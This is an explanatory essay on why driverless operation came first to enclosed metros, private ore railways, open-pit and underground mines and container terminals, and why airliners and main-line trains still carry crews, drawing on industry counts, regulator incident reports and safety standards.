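In February 1981 Kobe's Port Island Line opened as the first fully unattended urban system, according to Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine*. Lille followed in 1983, with short trains and doors along every platform edge. Both cities built new lines designed for driverless trains from the start. When London opened the Docklands Light Railway in 1987, computers drove the trains, but a staff member rode on each one.

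Converting an old line took much longer. Paris opened Line 1 in 1900 and finished converting it to driverless operation in 2012, after installing platform doors while the line was in service and running old and new trains together. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the Paris operator, describes the later conversion of Line 4. Work began in 2016. Driverless trains shared the line with driven ones from September 2022 to December 2023, then replaced them. Trespass incidents fell to zero in 2024, which RATP Dev credits to the platform doors.

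The most complete count is in *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA4 line, up from 13 in 2000. There were about 115 of these lines, 14% of the world's 831 metro lines, and they covered 2,279 km, or 11% of total metro length. Riyadh has since opened six more, totalling 176 km, so the world now has at least 120 lines and about 2,450 km. Narrower definitions give smaller totals. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports 1,686 km for 2023, which UITP counted with the consultants Roland Berger.

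Automated metros have grown fast, though more slowly than the industry expected. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 64 lines totalling 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and projected that the length would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects went to plan. The length slightly more than doubled. Current forecasts that it will double again by 2030 are based on similar lists of projects.

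### Ore trains in the Pilbara

Rio Tinto, a mining company that also runs driverless trucks, operates a private railway in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Its AutoHaul trains are the main exception to the rule that driverless trains need sealed track. They pass over 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. In December 2018 they became the first long-distance heavy freight trains to enter full driverless service. The railway then had 1,700 km of track linking 16 mines to the coast, and a train can be 2.4 km long.

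Jackson described the project in *Railway Gazette International* in 2019. The company had considered automation since the 1990s and ran a trial in 2006–07. It had to fit 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons with electronically controlled brakes, then install radio signalling based on the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard for European main lines. During 2017 the trains drove themselves with drivers on board to supervise. The safety regulator gave approval in May 2018. On 10 July a train carrying about 28,000 tonnes of ore ran 280 km with no one on board, according to *Hitachi Review*. By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trainsets were running unattended.

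Level crossings are the obvious hazard, and the company put the detectors beside the road instead of on the train. As a train approaches, cameras switch on and staff in Perth, 1,500 km away, can look at the crossing. If the sensors at an active crossing detect an obstruction, the signalling shortens the train's movement authority so that it stops before the road. The train receives a new authority once the crossing is clear. Fixed sensors can check the road long before it is visible from the train, which largely solves the problem of braking distance. If someone drives onto the crossing when the train is already too close to stop, the sensors cannot prevent a collision, and a train driver could not either.

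Between crossings, safety depends mainly on the desert being empty. Each locomotive has a collision detector and a video recorder, so that after an impact a controller can watch the recording and decide whether the train may continue. Neither device prevents collisions. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, lists a Rio Tinto feasibility study of forward-looking cameras that could recognise people and obstructions on the track, which suggests that the company does not consider the present arrangement complete.

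Drivers still work on parts of the same railway. Rio Tinto decided from the outset to run trains automatically only on the main line and in the mine areas, so people still drive at the ports and coastal yards. They also take trains through the loading stations at two mines and help push them up steep grades. Some former drivers work in response teams around the network, ready to inspect a stopped train or drive it away by hand.

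The restricted operating domain made AutoHaul feasible, but the company bought it for commercial reasons. The automatic trains' times varied by about 30 seconds on a 25-minute section, while human drivers' times varied by about five minutes either way. The World Economic Forum's *The future of automated rail transport* (2014) reported an expected saving of more than $100 million a year from needing over 500 fewer drivers. At that rate, savings on drivers' wages alone would cover the $940 million programme in about nine years. The company told unions that it wanted to raise productivity, not cut jobs, and it expected no redundancies in 2019.

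Rio Tinto also wanted to end the dangerous road journeys that drivers made to change shifts in remote places. The company's *Finding better ways to provide the materials the world needs* puts this travel at almost 1.5 million km a year. Shaun Robertson, Jackson's source at the company, called the reduction in road accident risk the biggest single safety improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from taking people off the roads, and would have been smaller on a city metro.

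### Why main lines mostly keep their drivers

The table arranges the rail cases from the most to the least enclosed.

| Type of line | What keeps people and vehicles away | Early driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Mail railway | Tunnel closed to the public | 1927 (London) |
| New metro | Tunnel, viaduct or fence; platform doors or sensors | 1981 (Kobe) |
| Converted metro | The same, with platform protection added later | 2012 (Paris Line 1) |
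| Private ore railway | Remoteness; detectors at crossings | 2018 (Pilbara) |
| Public main line | Partial fencing; barriers at many crossings | None in regular passenger service |

The order fits the domain explanation well. Some of the later dates have other causes, since operators had to see the technology work on new metros before they could convert old ones. But the gap at the bottom is hard to explain that way, because main-line operators have had decades to copy the metros and have far more track to automate.

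*A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to stricter safety requirements and to the open surroundings of main lines. *Milestone Determination* similarly argues that perception and proving safety are fundamentally different problems on a main line than on a fenced metro. A main line carries fast and slow passenger trains alongside freight, often with different owners and equipment. It also has level crossings, trespassers, animals and fallen trees, and much of it has no fence.

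*RailGoerl24* (2025) identifies watching the track as the obstacle to GoA3 and GoA4. It compares this with Nuremberg's metro, whose driverless trains need no onboard cameras to recognise people. The metro has no platform doors, but sensors at the stations detect anyone who falls onto the track and stop the trains, so here too the detection is in the infrastructure. A national railway would have to install such equipment along thousands of kilometres, which costs far too much for most lines. The alternative is to put the detection on the train.

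Braking distance limits what on-board sensors can do. A train that needs 1.4 km to stop from 160 km/h needs about 90 metres from 40 km/h, which is well within the range of cameras and lidar. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon conclude that on-board perception is useful only for trains running "on sight", slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, as in shunting yards or when entering a station. Railway professionals interviewed for earlier research behind *Milestone Determination* also thought that computer vision developed for cars could not be applied directly to trains.

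A human driver cannot stop for a person 500 metres away at that speed either. Much of what the driver can do is sound the horn, notice that the train has hit something, stop and report it. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) covers detecting the collision, using sensors that would register when a train strikes or runs over something. German researchers have so far formulated only initial requirements for such a system. The objects a train might hit range from branches and metal parts to people and animals, and each calls for a different response.

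This makes it important to decide what standard a driverless main-line train has to meet. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon note that the international safety standard for automated urban lines refers to preventing collisions with obstacles and people, while the German main-line proposal refers mostly to detecting them. A fenced metro can meet the stricter wording, but a fast train on open track cannot, with or without a human driver. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) proposes measuring how well human drivers perform to give regulators a benchmark. If regulators accept that benchmark, the requirement for open lines may be much lower than for metros.

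Trials have shown that the sensors can work, but not yet how often they fail. Germany's rail digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, has tested several sensor concepts in laboratories and on trains and found them feasible. *RailGoerl24* is a set of images for training software to detect people on and near the track, made because few such datasets exist. Approval would need miss rates measured over many hours and in bad weather. *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026), from the European Union's rail research programme, Europe's Rail, names GoA4 as the target by 2030 for main lines and trams. That looks optimistic for lines where researchers are still collecting images to train detection software.

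Partial automation has spread more easily than full automation. Since 2021, suburban trains in Hamburg have driven themselves on a section of main line under ETCS, with a driver in the cab. Their level of automation is roughly that of the Victoria line in 1968. The driver's main remaining task is watching the track for obstacles, which tunnels make unnecessary.

### Enclosed lines that still have drivers

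Enclosed track has not been enough to automate most metro lines fully. About 86% have not reached GoA4, the grade at which trains can run without staff on board. The Victoria line still has an operator in every cab, and Morning Star's *Union calls for more women to become Tube drivers* reported in 2026 that London Underground had recruited more than 500 drivers in two years, some of whom will drive new trains on the Piccadilly line.

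A line's age explains more of this than how enclosed it is. A city building a new line has to buy signalling and trains anyway, so driverless operation adds a limited amount to the cost. On an old line, the operator must replace equipment that still works and fit doors to platforms that may be curved or too weak to support them. RATP Dev notes that many metros run close to 20 hours a day, which leaves a few hours at night for maintenance and testing. Even replacing the automatic system on Paris Line 14, which was driverless from its opening, took 2,500 hours of tests.

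RATP Dev cites UITP figures showing that fully automated metros cost 15% to 30% less to operate than conventional lines. Both organisations have an interest in promoting automated metros, but even a 30% saving would take many years to cover the cost of converting a line, so cities tend to wait to convert until the trains or signals wear out. Eric Peissel, a consultant at the engineering firm WSP, recommends GoA3 for some old lines because it avoids the cost of platform doors.

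Old construction also makes evacuation harder. London's deep tunnels fit closely around the train and have no side walkway, so passengers leaving a stranded train must climb down at one end and walk along the track. New lines can be built with a walkway. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, predicts "a disaster in a system which runs on a third rail", the live rail that powers the train (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). Samuelsen represents people whose jobs are at stake, but his concern has a basis. RATP Dev, which runs driverless lines, acknowledges that incidents can escalate faster when passengers feel unattended, and recommends that operators be able to send staff quickly.

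Unions can delay conversion or raise its price. Samuelsen says they have fought off automation in New York and elsewhere. Paris also has strong transport unions but converted two busy lines, so union strength alone does not determine whether a line is automated. RATP Dev advises offering drivers transfers, promotion or retirement on a predictable schedule before the work begins. Some disputes with drivers are about issues other than automation, such as the new working arrangements that the London union RMT objects to in *Tube drivers' strike to go ahead*, from November 2026.

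Washington's metro shows how an accident can stop automation even on enclosed track. Its trains had some automatic features when it opened 50 years ago. In 2009 two trains collided near Fort Totten station and nine people died. Investigators blamed poor maintenance of the signalling that keeps trains apart (the first step in the sequence described above), not the system that drove them. McMurray reports that the operator nevertheless switched off automatic driving, and restored it on the Red Line only in 2024 and on the other lines a year later. Randy Clarke, the operator's chief executive, says the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation.

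In April 2026, Washington Metro's board backed a nearly $1 billion plan to upgrade the Red Line, including barriers at the platform edge. Driverless trains could run there from 2033 at the earliest, when the line will be 57 years old. Honolulu's elevated line has run driverless trains since it opened in 2023. Its project director reports no crash or injury linked to automation, though three years on one line is a short record.

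American robotaxis have overtaken most of the country's metros. David King, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, told McMurray that the public tolerates failures by private companies that it would not accept from the state. A robotaxi company also doesn't need platform doors or new signalling, and it has no existing drivers to reach an agreement with.

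## Mines and container ports: private ground with one operator

A haul truck is more like a car than a metro train is. It runs on tyres, has to steer, and shares its roads with vehicles that people drive. Yet mining companies have run driverless fleets of these trucks since 2008, twelve years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. The companies relied mostly on software that reserves stretches of road and on rules about who may drive nearby, in place of rails to hold the trucks on course and tunnels to keep people out.

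### How a driverless haul truck works

Haul trucks in an open-pit mine repeat the same trip all day. An excavator fills the truck with ore or waste rock, and the truck climbs out of the pit, tips its load at a crusher or a dump, and returns. At most mines with driverless trucks, people still operate the excavators and drive the bulldozers, the graders that level the roads, the water carts that keep dust down, and the light vehicles that carry staff.

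A driverless haul truck finds its position by satellite, supplemented by motion sensors, and compares it with a stored map of the surveyed haul roads. In Hitachi Construction Machinery's system, described in *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020), computers in the site office do the planning. A fleet management system chooses each truck's destination, and a traffic control system divides the route into sections and allows only one driverless truck at a time onto each.

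Hitachi's engineers took this method from railways. Hamada and Saito explain in *Hitachi Review* that a truck nearing the end of its section asks by radio for the next one. If the office computer refuses, the truck stops inside the section it already holds, much as a train stops within its movement authority. Trucks send few messages this way, so a radio network can support a larger fleet. Hamada and Saito estimate that one network could handle 175 vehicles, compared with 102 if the office tracked every position continuously. Their estimate assumes 2.5 crewed vehicles for each driverless truck.

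The software cannot reserve sections for crewed vehicles, because nobody can specify in advance where a grader or a water cart will go. Each crewed vehicle therefore carries a satellite receiver and a radio that report its position, and a screen that shows its driver which sections the trucks have reserved. The office computer projects a buffer area ahead of the vehicle. If the buffer overlaps a reserved section, the computer warns the driver and orders the truck to slow down or stop.

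Radar and lidar on the truck detect obstacles that the office computer has no record of. The truck also stops if it strays from its route, develops a fault or loses radio contact. As with Shladover's slow shuttle, needless stops are acceptable. They reduce production, but the section system normally keeps the next driverless truck from hitting the stopped one.

All this happens inside a controlled area. ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is the international safety standard for the machines and their supporting systems, and ISO confirmed it without changes in 2024. Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining* that the standard calls for the mine's operator to create an "autonomous operating zone", where machines may run themselves and an access system controls which people and vehicles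 enter. The standard leaves the required level of safety performance to the supplier's own risk assessment because conditions differ so much between mines.

Ishimoto and Hamada divide the protection into four layers. The mine provides the first, site rules and training, and the second, gates, barriers and signs. The manufacturer provides the third, the control functions described above, and the fourth, a few simple safety functions meant to work even if the control functions fail, such as a remote stop that people on site can trigger. The manufacturer's layers are designed on the assumption that the mine's are working. People enter the zone every day with permission, and Ishimoto and Hamada considered it difficult to isolate the trucks completely because staff still have to start them, repair them and drive them around workshops.

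### From a Japanese quarry to the Pilbara and China

Komatsu, a Japanese maker of mining machines, began testing driverless haulage in 1990, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work*. *Development of Offroad Unmanned Dump Truck Navigation System* (Horii, 1992) describes a driverless 85-ton Caterpillar truck already in production use at the Torigatayama limestone quarry in Japan. That single truck was working at least sixteen years before the first commercial fleet began in 2008, the year usually given as the start of driverless haulage.

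That fleet belonged to Codelco, Chile's state copper company. Komatsu (2018) dates the first trial with Codelco to 2005 and the commercial start to January 2008. International Mining reports that the trial took place at the Radomiro Tomic mine. The commercial fleet went to Gabriela Mistral, which International Mining's *AHS longevity in action* (2023) calls the first mine where every haul truck was driverless. Gabriela Mistral was a new mine, so Codelco could plan its roads and working practices around the trucks, much as Kobe and Lille had designed their metros for driverless trains. Late in 2008 Komatsu also supplied driverless trucks to Rio Tinto's West Angelas iron ore mine in the Pilbara, according to Mining Magazine's *Australia goes autonomous*.

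Australia led the world in driverless haul trucks for more than a decade. Mining Technology, a trade publication, counted 1,068 worldwide in May 2022, including 706 in Australia, 177 in Canada, 69 in China and 33 in Chile. It later reported that China's total rose from 562 in 2024 to 2,090 in July 2025, while Australia's rose from 927 to 1,024.

The latest count, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), lists 5,684 autonomous trucks on surface mines in July 2026. China has 3,843 of them, about two-thirds. Outside China, the total rose from 999 to 1,841 in four years. GlobalData includes trucks that are equipped to run autonomously but may still have drivers, so the number running driverless is lower. Chinese mines also tend to use smaller trucks than mines in the Pilbara, so their share of the rock moved is probably smaller than their share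 of the trucks.

Manufacturers report the same growth. Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in the largest size class, at a gold mine in Nevada, according to Resources Review. The Chinese company EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 autonomous trucks, according to the trade magazine Skillings, which also reports an agreement for 800 battery-electric ones in Xinjiang.

Restricted domains don't explain the timing of this growth. Chinese pits were as private in 2015 as in 2025, so something else must have changed, most likely the price of the technology or the cost and supply of drivers. Restriction has also not been enough to automate most mining. According to Mining Technology, autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines make up about 4.2% of the world's mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, although well over 10% of Australia's haul trucks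 are at least autonomous-ready.

### What the companies report

Nearly all the productivity figures come from companies that sell the trucks or have invested in them. Rio Tinto estimated in 2017 that each of its driverless trucks had worked about 700 hours more in the previous year than a truck with a driver, with load and haul costs about 15% lower. Most of the extra hours come from not stopping for breaks and shift changes. According to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*, a truck running around the clock needs five drivers to cover its shifts, while one controller per shift can supervise a whole driverless fleet.

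Interviews with controllers suggest that the supervision is harder than this implies. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) quotes a controller who looked after 25 trucks on average, with one colleague to build the routes, and called the work "relentless". Another researcher saw controllers go up to six hours without a break because nobody could replace them. Controllers can't feel the road, so they depend on people in the pit to tell them when to slow the trucks. Langlois expected to find people acting as buffers around any rigid machine, and in these mines a small number of controllers fill that role.

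Komatsu reports "zero system related injuries" over 5.3 billion tonnes hauled, a claim that covers only its own trucks and depends on what counts as system-related. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite an analysis of BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in the Pilbara, where the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Rio Tinto reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its conventional ones. Neither comparison controls for other changes at the mines, such as better road rules or newer equipment, but these are unlikely to explain differences this large entirely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who are critical of much else, accept that the collision risk is markedly lower.

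They also reviewed 53 summaries of driverless truck incidents in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's reserved path, and seven of those ended in a collision. Another ten were slides on wet roads. The summaries don't record hours worked, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate, but they show which parts of the arrangement fail.

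### A collision inside the zone

*Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a report by the state safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes one of the seven collisions, which happened at Jimblebar in August 2014. Driverless trucks were hauling waste rock on the night shift. The control room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would place it under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor. Planners had released the intersection and the loop for use in the control system, but nobody had marked or signposted them on the ground.

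A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go, and took evasive action on realising. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart in its path, and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

WorkSafe WA lists three direct causes: the two paths crossed, the new intersection existed only in the software, and the truck was going too fast for its response time. It also cites the mine's procedures for changing roads in the control system and the driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path.

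The water cart belonged in the zone and carried the required equipment, so a better fence would have made no difference. The failure was in the boundary around the truck's reserved path, which moves whenever a controller assigns a new route. The truck followed its mapped route, which the cart's driver had to learn from a screen while driving in the dark.

In a similar mismatch in May 2018, the error was in the software rather than on the ground. Staff had marked the edge of a driverless drill rig's area with cones, and someone then entered a new boundary incorrectly in the control system. The drill crossed the cones into an area where people were working, and stopped about 15 metres from a crewed drill after workers called the control room. A controlled zone is reliable only if the physical and software boundaries match after every change, and a working mine changes its roads constantly.

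Recovering a stopped truck is another task that brings workers close to autonomous trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021) describes two trucks that stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed and they lost network coverage. Two workers drove out to recover them by hand and were told to deactivate the light vehicles in the area, which removed the protective bubble that the system projected around those vehicles. Only the bubble had been holding the trucks, because no one had suspended them, so they resumed work as the workers were boarding. One worker managed to brake from the cab and the other stepped out of the way. Every component worked as intended, but the trucks' obstacle sensors did not detect a person about to climb aboard.

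People also adjust to cautious machines. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a light vehicle that drove through an intersection without giving way, passing within 10 metres of a truck that had braked for it. They suspect the driver was relying on the truck to stop, but on a wet road the truck might have slid.

Rain and water carts both make haul roads slippery, and a driverless truck may brake hard while sliding when gentler braking would work better. In March 2019, after heavy rain at Jimblebar, an empty driverless truck slid into a loaded one. Mining Technology reported their speeds as 14 and 27 km/h. Nobody was nearby. The state's code of practice contained little guidance on heavy rain beyond advising mines to stop work in bad weather.

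One response has been to automate the water truck. Caterpillar supplied the first driverless one to Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine. The truck adjusts its spray to its speed and shuts off the water when it stops, so that it doesn't soak the intersections. This removes one of the drivers most likely to cross a haul truck's path, and some of the wet patches.

### The rules for mines

The state code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), lists failure to turn a virtual intersection into an actual one among its example risks. It came out a year after the Jimblebar collision, but work on it probably began before the crash, since Canadian Mining Journal reports that it took 18 months. The state government described it as the world's first code for autonomous mining.

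The code asks mine planners to consider separate roads for light vehicles, control every entrance, check survey data and design the zone so that people and trucks meet as rarely as possible. It advises companies to start small and expand in stages. Companies in Western Australia must also submit a project management plan to the regulator, and introducing driverless machines at an existing mine counts as a substantial change that requires an addendum.

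### Underground mines

Satellite signals don't reach underground, so machines there navigate with laser scanners that measure the distance to the tunnel walls. The most common driverless machine underground is the loader, which digs up broken ore, carries it to a dump point and returns. More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated versions since 2006, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. An operator in a control room fills the bucket remotely, because digging into broken rock is the hardest part to automate. The loader then drives and dumps by itself.

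Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues adapted a road-vehicle ODD to these tunnels and found that the tunnels themselves already restrict some operating conditions. The rock walls limit where a machine can go and are easy to detect. Rain and snow matter only near the entrance, though water can still flood a roadway. They had to add conditions that roads don't have, such as tunnel lighting, ventilation, electrical supply, and passing places in tunnels where one lane serves both directions.

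Underground operators also do much more to keep people out. They currently clear all other equipment and pedestrians from the area where a driverless loader works, which is feasible because a barrier can close off a tunnel. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found no reports of injuries from these loaders and think the isolation is part of the reason. The isolation has failed at least once in a less harmful way, when staff started automated equipment while people were at another working face inside the isolated area.

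Isolating driverless machines restricts other crews' access. At Northparkes, a copper mine in New South Wales, using driverless loaders meant closing off sections of the mine that other crews needed to reach or pass through, which disrupted many of their tasks. The loaders carry slightly less per trip than crewed ones but move more overall because they keep working through shift changes and blasting. One person could control four of them at Northparkes, but crews settled on three because four was too tiring. Some mines that tried the technology gave it up.

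An open pit could in principle use the same isolation, but its trucks share the ground with excavators, graders and water carts for the whole shift. Surface mines therefore depend on reserved paths and position reports, and their collisions mostly involve crewed vehicles that were authorized to be there.

### Container ports

Ports had driverless fleets fifteen years before the Gabriela Mistral mine did. In 1993 the terminal operator ECT opened a container terminal in Rotterdam where automated guided vehicles, flat platforms without cabs, carried containers between cranes on the quay and cranes in the storage yard. Similar terminals opened at Altenwerder in Hamburg in 2002 and, on a much larger scale, at Yangshan in Shanghai in 2017.

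The guided vehicles locate themselves from markers set into the pavement, and a central computer assigns their routes and keeps them apart. They move at about the speed of a bicycle. People operate the quay cranes, from the cab or remotely, but nobody walks or drives in the vehicles' area during normal work. Lorries from the public road collect their containers on the landward side of the yard, outside this area.

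Ports could start earlier partly because their ground does not change. A terminal is flat, paved and small enough to fill with markers, but a mine's roads move as the pit grows, which makes buried markers impractical. Large driverless mining fleets needed accurate satellite positioning, and the American GPS network was not fully operational until 1995. Horii's quarry truck used another form of guidance, but it did not lead to a fleet.

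Containers also make automation easier, because vehicles carry the same few shapes whatever is inside, as Kiva's robots do with their racks. Shipping companies standardised containers decades before anyone automated a terminal. Most terminals still use drivers, though, including many with the same fences, pavement and containers as the automated ones.

### Which restrictions were already there

Operators found some of these restrictions when they arrived and had to make the others.

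| Site | Found in place | Created by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Open-pit mine | Private, often remote land; a few destinations; open sky; one company in charge of all the drivers | Surveyed roads, reserved sections, positioning units on crewed vehicles, radio network, gates |
| Underground mine | Rock walls, little weather, few routes | Barriers, removal of people and other machines, radio network |
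| Container terminal | Security fence, flat ground, standard boxes | Markers in the pavement, a separate area for guided vehicles, handover points for lorries |

Researchers disagree about how easy open pits are for autonomous trucks. *OpenMines* (2024) calls the open pit an ideal place for early autonomous driving because it has good light and nothing to block radio signals. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024) points out that a pit's roads and retaining walls are made of the same material, with no kerbs or painted lines, so a truck's sensors have more trouble finding the edge of the road than they would in a city. Both can be right, because a pit has less traffic than a street, and satellite positioning with a surveyed map lets the truck follow a road whose edges it may not recognise.

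The restrictions an operator has to create cost the most, but like railway track they pay for themselves because the trips repeat. Trucks at the Gabriela Mistral mine had moved a billion tonnes by 2023, or about 3.4 million trips at roughly 290 tonnes a load.

Much of the control also depends on the company's authority over its own site, where every vehicle in the zone must report its position or travel with an escort. Even so, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that vehicles without the reporting equipment had entered active zones unescorted. Central command also improves efficiency. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023) describes software that adjusts the speeds of all the trucks together so that they reach intersections and loading points without queuing, which works only if every truck reliably follows its speed commands.

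## Aviation: much automation, but pilots still on board

Aviation is a hard case for the idea that restricted operating domains explain early autonomy. An airliner follows an assigned route through controlled airspace, and its autopilot does nearly all the flying. In 2015 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* on a survey in which Boeing 777 pilots said they flew by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight, and Airbus pilots said half that. Yet passenger airliners still carry at least two pilots. If a restricted domain were enough to remove the crew, airliners should have lost theirs well before mine vehicles did.

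### From Sperry's gyroscopes to landing in fog

Lawrence Sperry, the son of an American gyroscope maker, showed a working autopilot to a crowd near Paris in June 1914. Flying low along the Seine, he held both hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation when the aircraft around it tilts, so Sperry's device could measure the tilt and move the control surfaces to cancel it.

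Aircraft could be automated early because the air is mostly empty. An aircraft can fly straight and level for many minutes without meeting anything, while a car that only drove straight would leave the road at the first bend. In 1947 a US Air Force transport plane flew from Newfoundland to England on automatic controls, including the take-off and landing, while its crew watched.

A modern autopilot holds the heading, height and speed it receives. On most airliners those targets come from a flight management system, a computer that spread through airline fleets in the 1980s. Pilots enter the route as a list of points. The computer works out the aircraft's position from motion sensors, radio beacons and satellites, calculates economical speeds and heights, and directs the autopilot from one point to the next.

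On long ocean flights in the 1940s, the cockpit often held two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s, better radios, navigation equipment and engine monitoring had made all of them but the pilots unnecessary on new airliners.

British engineers worked on automatic landing because fog kept closing London's airports. A government research unit took up the problem in 1945, and in June 1965 a Trident airliner arriving in London from Paris made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers. An automatic landing today runs roughly like this:

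1. The autopilot locks on to two radio beams from the airport. One marks the centre line of the runway and the other a descent path of about 3 degrees. At 140 knots (72 metres per second), following that path means sinking at just under 4 metres per second.
2. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground. At about 15 metres the autopilot raises the nose, the throttles close and the descent slows to a gentle touchdown.
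3. The autopilot follows the centre-line beam along the runway while the brakes slow the aircraft.

For landings in the thickest fog, an airliner runs two or three autopilot channels at once and compares them, so that one faulty channel cannot steer it into the ground. Vehicles and taxiing aircraft can distort the radio beams that guide the landing, so controllers keep them well back from the runway and space arrivals further apart, which reduces landings per hour. The wind must also stay within set limits. Pilots therefore land by hand whenever they can see well enough, and the usual estimate is that about 1% of airline landings are automatic.

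### Licences, routes and spacing

Only licensed pilots with permission may fly at an airliner's cruising height, whereas anyone may walk into a street. In the United States, every aircraft above 18,000 feet needs a clearance from air traffic control, which sets its route and height. Controllers normally keep aircraft under radar control at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and allow a horizontal separation of 3 nautical miles near airports.

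This spacing gives an autopilot tens of seconds to respond, which Shladover, in Scientific American, contrasted with the fractions of a second available to a car. An airliner flying 20 metres per second faster than one ahead of it on the same route needs almost eight minutes to close a gap of 9.3 km. Two airliners meeting head-on at 250 metres per second each would close the same gap in under 19 seconds, which is one reason controllers assign different heights to traffic flying in opposite directions. On a country road, two oncoming cars 50 metres apart, each doing 80 km/h, meet in 1.1 seconds and normally pass a metre or two from each other.

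If air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart, a separate device on board exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and directs one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before they would meet. With these systems, as with railway signalling, the autopilot does not need to recognise anything by sight.

The arrangement depends on everyone taking part. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with a regional airliner landing in Washington, and 67 people died. The controller had allowed the helicopter's crew to avoid the airliner by sight, and the helicopter was not transmitting its position through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second. Some aircraft may legally fly without it, including many gliders, balloons and crop dusters at low altitude.

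In normal flight an airliner's task is much simpler than a car's, although controllers cannot restrict the weather or keep birds away from engines. Shladover thought the software for an automated car would have to be orders of magnitude more complex than an airliner's. On that evidence, the second premise of the domain explanation, that restriction makes the machine's task easier, holds for aircraft too. The crew stays on board to handle failures.

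### No safe stop in mid-air

A metro train, mine truck or robot taxi that cannot continue can usually stop, which is the minimal risk condition that Level 4 depends on. An aircraft in trouble has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, and regulators allow some twin-engined airliners to cross oceans on routes three hours or more from the nearest runway. Without pilots, the automatic system would have to handle the fault, plan a diversion, fly it and land, possibly with damaged controls or missing instruments.

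The harm term in the risk sum from the second section is also far larger, because one crash can kill hundreds of people. Aviation regulators therefore require that any failure which would be catastrophic be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The number comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the allowance among them gives

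10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure.

The standard is often misquoted as a limit on crashes. It applies to each kind of failure separately, and it leaves out crew mistakes.

Nobody can test for such a rate directly, since by the rule given earlier the test would take 3 billion failure-free hours. Engineers reach it by duplicating components. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and a second, independent one can do its job, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Duplicating software does not help in the same way, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so manufacturers check each step of its development. Shladover put software checking at half the cost of a new aircraft, and thought car makers could not afford aviation's duplicated hardware in a consumer product.

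Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. In 1989 a disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no normal means of steering. No designer had written a procedure or program for this. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, with an off-duty instructor working the throttles. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

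Small failures matter more to the argument because they are common. In 2019, Holbrook and colleagues at NASA cited an industry finding that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Most of these are minor, and an automatic system could probably handle many of them. But the usual statistic, that human error contributes to most accidents, leaves out the far more numerous occasions when pilots coped. Nobody knows how many of those flights would have ended badly without a crew, so neither figure shows whether an airliner without pilots would be safer.

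Regulators also certify aircraft on the assumption that a trained crew will respond to certain faults. That assumption failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight control software could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. In 2018 and 2019, two crews did not, and 346 people died. Removing the pilots from an existing design would mean redoing every analysis that relies on them.

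### One pilot instead of two

Manufacturers have looked at options between a two-pilot cockpit and a pilotless one. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of two such proposals. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip, with help from the ground and a redesigned cockpit. European rules currently require at least two pilots on large airliners.

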